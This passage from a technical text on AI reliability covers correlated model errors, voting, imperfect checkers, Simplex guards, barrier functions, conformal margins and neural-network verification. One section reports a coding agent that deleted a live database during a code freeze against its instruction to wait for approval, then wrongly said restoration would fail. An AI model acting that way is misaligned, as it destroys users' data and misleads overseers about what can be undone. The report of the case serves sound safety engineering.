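Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and a vote easily removes an outlier like that. The remaining failures seem to come from inputs on which many of the programs fail. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 31% of all possible groups of three would contain at least two of them and fail on all 419. The average would then be 131, which is what Ron and colleagues measured.

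*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

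### Shared errors across language models

Models' errors overlap outside programming too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. This matters for voting because a wrong answer is more likely to win when the models that err choose the same one.

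Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Checking one accurate model's answers with another is therefore less likely to expose the errors that remain.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of independent outputs used earlier for camera images, nine such judges are worth

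$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91% of the time. "Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, and the test deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings.

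Voting, like any method that ends by picking one of the models' answers, can't be right when all the models are wrong, so the rate at which they all fail together limits its accuracy. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The rate was 7.9% for programming and 12.7% for science questions without answer options. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair of models predicted 2.3% for the mathematics problems, less than half the measured rate. Pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, for the same reason that they couldn't determine whether three steps of a task all succeed.

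Choosing the right model for each question is also difficult. On a mixed set of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, while a perfect choice of model for each question would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of choosing a model from the wording of the question. The best achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance, and the others achieved none.

People often recommend pairing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, using a probe to read each model's verdict from its internal states. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share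 rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because joint errors depend on how often each model errs as well as on the correlation, so a more independent but less accurate partner may bring no benefit.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labelled data. They gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The method gives only a lower limit on shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one.

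### A million steps without an error

Voting works best when errors are close to random, and a long task can be arranged to make them so. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of completing it unaided.

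The MAKER system calls the model separately for every move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Because each call leaves out the longer history, an early mistake there can't confuse the model later. MAKER discards answers that are too long or wrongly formatted, because these often come from runs in which the model's reasoning has gone wrong. It then collects votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.

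If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

When p is 99.9%, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a thousand for k = 1, one in a million for k = 2 and one in a billion for k = 3. Each extra vote of lead makes an error about a thousand times less likely, so the task can be about a thousand times longer for the same overall risk of error. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table gives the smallest lead needed for a 95% chance of completing the whole task without an error.

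| Error rate of one vote | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The system made all million moves correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, although one took 18 rounds.

A single successful run is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed. By the Clopper-Pearson calculation, it supports only a success rate of at least 5%, at 95% confidence. The voting record is better evidence, since the number of undecided moves fell from round to round about as fast as the formula predicts. Before the full run, the researchers had also collected two sets of answers to 10,000 random moves and found no move on which both were wrong. That is encouraging but still consistent with shared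 errors on about 300 of the million moves.

The formula requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, not just on average. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on one move. With a lead of three, the vote gets that move right 23% of the time, and with a lead of ten, less than 2%. *LEAD* (2026) reports this failure in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle. The model made systematic errors on a few hard moves, and extra votes converged on the same wrong answer.

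MAKER therefore suits tasks that someone can divide in advance into small steps, each with a short description and an answer that a program can compare with others. Reading a million separate fields from forms might qualify. The invoice company's supplier disputes don't, because nobody knows the steps until the agent has read the correspondence. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested whether the model could follow a known strategy, not whether it could discover one, and that a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. They have begun to let the model divide the task itself, with votes on each division, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

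### What a checker establishes

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A checker that accepts or rejects each answer can then work where voting fails, because one right answer among many wrong ones is enough.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an answer that violates its specification, the written statement of what counts as right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and a sound checker accepts every right answer. The system never submits a wrong answer, but it has an 11% chance of having no answer after ten attempts and about a 1% chance after twenty. A system can usually handle a missing answer, for instance by asking a person.

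Checkers differ in what their acceptance establishes:

| Checker | What acceptance establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gives the expected output on the tested inputs | Its output on any other input |
| Type checker | The program never mixes certain kinds of data, such as adding a date to an amount | The calculation itself |
| Solver | No input covered by the model of the program breaks a stated rule | The rule or the model |
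| Proof checker | The theorem follows from the stated axioms | Whether it is the theorem that people wanted |

A solver is a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. To check whether another program follows a rule, engineers use the solver to search for an input that makes the program break the rule. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input in the model, but the solver may run out of time without an answer.

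A sound checker guarantees only that an output meets the specification. If the specification for a sorting program just requires the output to be in ascending order, a proof checker will accept a correct proof for a program that always returns an empty list. The invoice company could reject any reading in which the items and tax don't add up to the total. This would catch a misread total of €1,840 on an invoice for €1,480, but not a payment to the wrong supplier.

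Tests can accept wrong programs because they cover only some inputs. Every program in the two missile experiments had passed 200 tests, including the programs that later failed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes proof checkers, whose acceptance is reliable, from tests and language-model judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers. With a test or judge as the checker, more attempts cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones that pass.

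### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, τ the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Among accepted answers, the share that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{\tau p+f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 20% of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 4 of the 24 accepted answers (16.7%) are wrong. The error rate is this high, even though the checker rejects 95% of wrong answers, because wrong attempts are four times as common as right ones.

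If the system retries until the checker accepts something, the 16.7% stays the same, because every attempt faces the same odds. However, the chance that the system eventually submits a wrong answer rises, since it gives up less often. Iyengar derives the probability of submitting a right answer within N attempts:

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted (0.2), and s is the probability that it is accepted at all (0.24). The result can't exceed a/s, or 83.3%, however large N becomes.

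| Attempts allowed | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 12.4% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 83.0% | 16.6% | 0.4% |

Retries are riskier when tasks differ in difficulty, as real tasks do. Suppose the model gets 40% of attempts right on half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its average is still 20%, and after one attempt 16.7% of accepted answers are still wrong. But on the tasks it never solves, any accepted answer is wrong, and the chance that the checker accepts one is 40% within ten attempts and over 99% within a hundred. Across all tasks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 34% with ten attempts, and eventually to 53%.

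Such differences in difficulty are common. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never got 44 of the 128 problems right.

The best number of attempts can therefore be small even when attempts cost nothing. Stroebl and colleagues let models retry programming tasks until their code passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to find wrong programs that had passed. When they subtracted a penalty for each wrong program, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties, it was zero, meaning that the model was not worth using.

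A checker can also reject correct answers. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs software and a language model that judges its repairs. With one attempt per task, the agent fixed 32.5% of the problems without the judge and 25.1% with it, because the judge rejected good repairs and the agent could not try again.

A checker's error rate depends on the model that it checks. Iyengar ran the same basic tests on programs by 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, whose mistakes are presumably subtler. The stronger model's accepted programs can still be more reliable, because it makes fewer mistakes. For example, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time, 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. But a company that switches models needs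 to measure its checker's error rate again.

Adding more judges brings back the problem of shared errors. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that, for a third of them, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one brought almost no benefit, as it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, it raised the share of right answers submitted by 4.8 percentage points. Deciding whether extra judgements are worth using therefore requires a trial on labelled tasks of the same kind.

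Improving the checker usually reduces errors more than retrying does. In the example where 20% of attempts are right, a checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers instead of 5% lowers the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 16.7% to 3.8%. Adding a second check to the original 5% checker would lower that share to 1% if the second check also accepted 5% of wrong answers and its errors were independent, but would leave it at 16.7% if both checks missed the same errors.

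To get an error bound, engineers can treat the whole loop of attempts and checks as one component. They run it on held-out tasks with the same attempt limit as in deployment, count the tasks that end in a wrong answer, and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound from that count. The bound accounts for shared errors and uneven difficulty without a model of either, but it applies only to that combination of model, checker and attempt limit. Retrying also requires that a rejected attempt has no consequences. This is true of a draft ledger entry but not of a car's steering, so a guard has to approve each steering action before the car carries it out.

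## Safety guards, fallback controllers and proofs about the closed loop

A guard is a monitor that can replace an action before it takes effect. The learned component can then make mistakes without causing harm, as long as the guard reacts in time and has a safe alternative. The invoice company has an easy one, because it can leave a doubtful entry unposted until a clerk has looked at it. A moving car can't pause like that, so its guard has to make sure that a safe response will still exist a moment from now.

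### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design for this purpose. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers in running systems. Today the high-performance controller is often a learned component, with the safe controller as its fallback.

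The fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A learned controller may drive a car across a city while its fallback can only brake, which makes the fallback simple enough to verify.

The monitor must switch before the fallback loses its ability to keep the system safe. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond, and the learned controller can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. At each check, the monitor does the following:

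1. It assumes the worst that could happen before the brakes respond. If the fallback takes over only at the next check, the car could accelerate for 0.3 seconds. It would then have covered 6.1 metres and be moving at 20.9 metres per second.
2. It computes the distance that the fallback would need to stop from that speed, which is 20.9²/(2 × 6), or 36.4 metres.
3. It adds the two distances. If the obstacle is at least 42.5 metres away, the learned controller stays in charge until the next check. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

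With speed v, delay τ, maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ and braking deceleration $a_{\text{br}}$, the condition for leaving the learned controller in charge at distance d is

$$d\;\ge\; v\tau+\tfrac12 a_{\max}\tau^2+\frac{(v+a_{\max}\tau)^2}{2a_{\text{br}}}$$

If a check succeeds, the fallback will still be able to stop the car in time after the next check, whatever the learned controller does in between. If the next check fails, the fallback takes over and stops the car. The car therefore never hits the obstacle, provided that it starts far enough away. If the monitor triggered the fallback only when the obstacle was 33.3 metres away, the car's stopping distance at 20 metres per second, the car would in the worst case hit the obstacle at about 10.5 metres per second.

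The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. The fallback must start before the system leaves this region. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) states the same requirement for a more general class of systems.

One formula describes the recoverable region for a braking car, but finding that region for a drone in wind is the hardest part of the design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes several approaches. Engineers can compute a region in advance, so that the monitor only needs to predict one step ahead. This takes very little computation, but if the region is too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily. Other monitors calculate during operation whether the system can still return to the region. Others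 check a whole sequence of commands and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

Unnecessary switches to the fallback are a problem because it usually can't finish the task. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes *Neural Simplex*, which reduces these switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely. A shield only removes the unsafe actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. If W is the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, the allowed actions in state s are

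$$A_{\text{allowed}}(s)=\{a:\ \text{every state that can follow } s \text{ under } a \text{ is in } W\}$$

A computer can find W by starting with all states that are not failures. It removes every state in which no action is guaranteed to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

Suppose a robot moves towards a wall in whole squares. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and then moves as many squares as its new speed. At a speed of 3, it needs three free squares to stop, since it moves two squares, then one, then none. If it has six free squares, the shield forbids speeding up, because that would leave two squares at a speed of 4, too few to stop. Keeping its speed would leave three squares at a speed of 3, which is just enough. At the next step, the shield allows only slowing down.

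Steering angles and accelerations are continuous, so a guard can also adjust an action slightly instead of forbidding it. A control barrier function h measures how much safety margin is left. It is positive in the interior of the safe region and 0 at its edge. The guard chooses the action closest to the learned controller's choice that doesn't use up the margin too quickly:

$$u=\arg\min_{u'}\;(u'-u_{\text{learned}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa h$$

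The constant κ determines how fast the margin h may shrink. The permitted rate falls to 0 as the margin does, so h never becomes negative.

For the car, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the current stopping distance. The table shows what the guard allows at 20 metres per second with κ = 1 per second.

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² |
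| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

At 50 metres, the filter changes a learned controller's command to hold speed into gentle braking, but it leaves a command to brake at 2 metres per second squared unchanged. The Simplex monitor would not intervene at that distance and would brake fully from about 42.5 metres. The table assumes continuous control and brakes that respond at once, so a real filter needs an extra margin for delays, as the Simplex monitor does. Such filters can also chatter, switching rapidly between different corrections.

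### A code freeze that nothing enforced

A guard has to work even when the learned component ignores its instructions. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. He had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

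The freeze evidently existed only as an instruction to the model, because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. The instruction made a deletion less likely, but nothing checked the agent's actions before they ran. Database permissions can block a deletion entirely, provided that the agent can't get around them, for instance by finding a password in a file.

Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent had wrongly said that restoring the database would not work. An operator should therefore not rely on the agent's account of whether its actions are reversible.

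Replit made most of its fixes outside the model. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would "prevent this categorically", according to NDTV. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases acts as a shield because it removes an action the agent could otherwise take. Better restoration enlarges the recoverable region because a deletion that someone can undo is no longer a catastrophe.

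### What the guarantees assume

Simplex, shields and barrier functions can each give a non-probabilistic guarantee that a failure never happens. The guarantee holds only if the model of the system's dynamics is correct, the guard has accurate information about the system's state and enough time to react, and the fallback works. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) add in *Pixels to Proofs* that classical methods typically need hand-designed safe or unsafe sets.

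Small errors in these premises can have large effects. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, a monitor still set for 6 will switch at 42.5 metres, and the car could hit the obstacle at almost 15 metres per second. In the Tempe crash, Uber's one-second delay left no time to react, and the operator serving as the fallback was looking at a phone.

Fallback controllers rarely act, so engineers can easily neglect to test them. To limit the failure rate of the guarded system, they can add up bounds on how often each premise of the safety proof fails, as in a failure budget.

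### When learned perception supplies the state

The guard's weakest assumption is usually that it knows the true state of the system. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe a vision-based system as a loop. A camera turns the true state and conditions such as lighting into an image. A network estimates the state from the image, the controller chooses an action from the estimate, and the action changes the true state. Engineers can often write exact rules for the controller and the physics, but not for the camera image or the network.

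If the guard receives the same estimate as the controller, the network's errors affect both. If the network overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 5 metres, the Simplex monitor switches at a true distance of 37.5 metres instead of 42.5, and the car could hit the obstacle at almost 8 metres per second. If the network misses the obstacle entirely, the guard never intervenes, even though its rules work as proved.

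One response is to give the guard a different source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. It notes that different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer design faults than copies of a learned component do.

Another response is to make the monitor allow for what it can't observe. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor receives only the vehicles' apparent positions. The researchers use simulated runs to learn an interval for the probability of each possible change in the situation, and the monitor reports the highest risk that these intervals allow. If the probability that a vehicle enters the runway is between 10% and 30%, it uses 30%. If the true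 probabilities lie within the intervals, the reported risk is never lower than the best possible estimate from the same observations. But even that estimate can be wrong, because the sensors may miss a vehicle.

### Conformal margins

Engineers can also measure how large the errors are and leave room for them. Suppose a car must stay at least b metres away from a pedestrian, and a network predicts where the pedestrian will walk over the next few seconds. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard method, which applies split conformal prediction to whole paths. Engineers record how pedestrians walk and score each recorded path by its largest prediction error at any moment. For a chosen failure probability α, these scores give a threshold q. The car then plans a route that stays at least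 b + q metres from every predicted position.

With probability at least 1 − α, the pedestrian is never more than q metres from the predicted position. If the car stays at least b + q metres from that position, its true distance from the pedestrian is then at least (b + q) − q = b throughout. If b is 2 metres and q is 1.5, the car has to stay 3.5 metres from the predicted path. The same correction fixes the braking monitor. If q is 5 metres for the distance estimate, the monitor should switch at an estimated distance of 47.5 metres.

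Each score covers a whole path, so the guarantee does too, and engineers don't have to divide α among the moments. A real car would still need a very small α and therefore many recorded paths. The guarantee also assumes that new paths are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which may not be true if pedestrians react to how the car drives.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies the same idea to uncertainty in the robot's own motion. The planner uses an approximate model of the robot, so the real robot drifts from the planned path. The researchers measured the largest drift in 100 calibration problems and computed q from it. They then enlarged every obstacle by q and shrank the goal region by q, so that any ordinary planner could solve the adjusted problem.

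The test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, whose approximate model was a neural network. Each problem had five randomly placed obstacles, and random disturbances affected the flight. Without a margin, the drone completed about 55% of its tasks. It completed about 80% with a margin for a 30% guarantee, and all of them with a margin for a 90% guarantee. The completion rates exceeded the guarantees partly because a drone that drifts further than q doesn't necessarily hit anything.

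These percentages include only problems for which the planner found a route, and larger margins made routes harder to find. The guarantee holds on average over all problems, so the failure rate among flights that take place can be higher, as with the due dates that the invoice company selected for posting. The researchers also computed each drift from ten control sequences per problem, whereas the proof requires the drift under the worst possible sequence. The margins still met their targets in every test.

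Nath and colleagues' method plans directly from camera images. A network turns each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how an action will change the list. They calibrated one margin for errors in these predictions and another for a learned classifier that judges whether a predicted list breaks a safety limit. The table shows how often a simulated robot stayed within its limits.

| Task and limit | With margins | Same planner without margins |
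|---|---|---|
| Move a cube, keeping the gripper below 9 cm | 94.3% | 25% to 31% |
| Move a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% to 78% |
| Move a jointed arm, keeping one joint within a range | 100% | 100% |

Adding margins on the rope task lowered the share of runs that reached the goal only slightly, from 92% to 89%. Each result with margins comes from only 35 runs. For the cube, 33 of the 35 runs were safe, so the violation rate is at most about 17%, at 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that prediction errors during control are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. The researchers collected varied practice runs to make this more plausible, but a controller that searches for the best plan may reach situations that are rare in those runs.

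A margin that holds 90% of the time doesn't limit how bad the other 10% can be. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) therefore extends conformal risk control to measures such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. A planner that minimises this average penalises large misses more than small ones. The method needs an estimate of the loss distribution to identify the worst cases, so in practice its guarantee depends on that estimate.

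### Proofs about a network

Engineers can try to prove that a network makes no errors within a certain region of inputs, instead of measuring its errors. A typical property to prove is that the network keeps the same label for an image when every pixel changes by at most a small amount. Testing can't establish this because the region contains too many images to test.

A verifier bounds the network's output over a whole region of inputs at once. Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between 0.4 and 0.6, computes max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x), and adds them. Each term is between 0 and 0.1, so the output is at most 0.2. If the property to be proved is that the output never exceeds 0.15, this bound is too loose, because it doesn't account for the fact that both terms can't be large for the same x. The verifier then splits the region at 0.5. In each half, one of the terms is always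 0, so the output is at most 0.1 and the property holds.

Large networks contain millions of such terms, and each split can double the number of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current verifiers attempt. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also combines bounds and splits, but its bounds are much tighter than those in the example. The table lists some of the networks.

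| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a learned quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems the tools were given, which they did not necessarily solve. The number of parameters can also mislead, because some properties of VGGNet-16 allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are especially difficult. The proposed vision transformers had to have very few layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property set for them covers changes of one brightness level out of 255.

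The quadrotor problem concerns the closed loop rather than a single output. The verifier has to prove that the controller steers the drone back to a stable state from anywhere in a given region, by showing that a quantity resembling energy, called a Lyapunov function, keeps falling. However, another small network approximates the drone's physics, so the proof applies to that approximation and not to a real drone.

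Many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a property that holds by a very small margin in the proof may fail on real hardware.

For language models, the region a proof must cover can contain too many inputs to check individually. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every input. Proofs therefore require a set of inputs with a restricted structure that the verifier can analyse as a whole.

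Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it only needs their outputs. Engineers add random noise to, say, 1,000 copies of an image, run the network on each copy and use the most common label. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the Clopper-Pearson calculation gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.3% of all possible noisy copies would get it. If p is this lower bound and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the most common label stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

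$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The rule works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions overlap too much for the majority to change.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, R is about 1.23. A change of size R spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical colour image alters each value by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. A change of the same size concentrated in a few pixels can alter each of them much more. The method needs 1,000 runs per image, and heavy noise usually lowers accuracy. Its guarantee applies to the majority label of the noisy copies, not to the label the network gives the original image.

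Both kinds of proof cover only the region that engineers choose. A proof about small changes to a photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover the same sign in fog or from another angle, because those images differ from the photograph by far more than one brightness level. Even proofs for 10,000 photographs don't cover the next one. These proofs also show only that the label stays the same, so a network can provably give the same wrong label throughout a region.

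Region proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a region can cover a whole class of encounters. If a camera and another network produce those numbers, the proof again depends on how accurate the numbers are.

### Contracts between tested and proved parts

Engineers can prove that some parts of a system are correct but can only test others, so they need a way to combine the evidence. They can use contracts, which specify what each component guarantees and under what assumptions. For example, engineers can prove that a controller meets the contract "if the measured distance is below the danger threshold, the controller brakes fully". For perception, they can work backwards and calculate how accurate the network has to be for the proof about the rest of the loop to hold.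 Peper and colleagues describe these requirements, which are called perception contracts.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that combines proofs, simulation tests and stated assumptions into one error bound. The main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser sensor's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The third, a learned camera system, has no guarantee. The car uses the median of the three readings.

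If the radar and the laser sensor are both accurate to within a metre, the middle of the three readings is too, even if the camera is wrong. This argument covers 35% of the simulated situations without any tests, so the tool can use all its simulation time on the other 65%.

The tool then adds up the failure probabilities of the parts, as in a failure budget, so the failures don't have to be independent. It multiplies the confidence levels of the pieces of evidence, which it assumes are independent. The braking example assumes, with 99.9% confidence, that full braking slows the car as required at least 99% of the time. The perception tests also have 99.9% confidence, so the confidence level for the whole system is 99.8%.

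After eight hours of simulation, the tool could guarantee that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% without the sensor guarantees. Vin and colleagues report that it beat the simpler method's eight-hour result in 15 minutes. Skipping 35% of the simulations lets the tool cover only about 50% more cases in the same time, which isn't enough to explain such a large gap. Part of the difference may come from simulated sensors occasionally violating the guarantees that the proof assumes.

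The second example is easier to interpret. A simulated drone has to fly along a wall in wind without coming too close to the wall or the floor. Proofs and assumptions cover 53% of the situations. After eight hours, the bound on failures was 0.19%, compared with 0.39% for testing the whole system. This is about the improvement one would expect, since spending the same budget on only the remaining 47% of situations allows about twice as many tests of them.

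Contracts also save work when a component changes. If engineers retrain the camera network, they have to repeat its tests but not the proof about the brakes. Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but the AI agent Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. The tool generates each theorem from the contracts and checks the result with a proof checker, so an error by the agent can't produce a false proof.

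The bounds apply only to the simulated car and drone. If real rain disrupts the sensors more than simulated rain does, or if a manufacturer's guarantee is wrong, the true failure rate can be higher than the bound. A guarantee of 94.59% would be far too weak for a car on the road, since it allows failures in more than 5% of cases.

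## When conditions change, and when the system's own actions change them

The invoice company's error bounds hold only while new invoices resemble the tested ones. Outside events can change the invoices, and other systems can change their own inputs through the decisions they make. For example, if a car drives more assertively, pedestrians will behave differently from the ones in its calibration data.

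### How much coverage a shift can remove

The total variation distance between two sources of data is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The total variation distance between two sources is 0 if they are identical and 1 if a single case is always enough to tell them apart. If the share of handwritten invoices rises from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the probability of the event "handwritten" changes by 10 points. No other event changes by more, so the distance is 0.1.

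Coverage is the probability that a conformal set contains the right answer, so it can't change by more than the distance either. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) that sets calibrated on the old data lose at most this much coverage on the new data. In the invoice example, a 90% guarantee becomes an 80% guarantee. The actual loss is often smaller. With the earlier coverage rates of 95% for printed invoices and 45% for handwritten ones, doubling the handwritten share lowers coverage only from 90% to 85%.

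The limit can also be useless. If a new law requires a code on every invoice, anyone can tell old invoices from new ones, so the distance is 1 even if the reader ignores the code. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that engineers can compare the scores of the correct answers instead of the invoices themselves. A change that does not affect those scores then does not weaken the guarantee.

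Barber and colleagues also let engineers give older cases less weight. If held-out case i has weight $w_i$, which must not depend on the data, then

$$\text{coverage loss}\;\le\;\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data and its distribution after case $i$ and the new case swap places. If the cases are independent, $d_i$ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case, because the swap changes two positions.

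Suppose invoices drift slowly, so that the distance between the newest invoice and an earlier one grows by 0.0001 for each invoice in between. With 1,000 held-out invoices of equal weight, the formula bounds the coverage loss at about 10 points. If each invoice instead has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the bound falls to about 2 points. But the weighted invoices are then equivalent to only about 100 cases, so the company can't get a guarantee above 99%.

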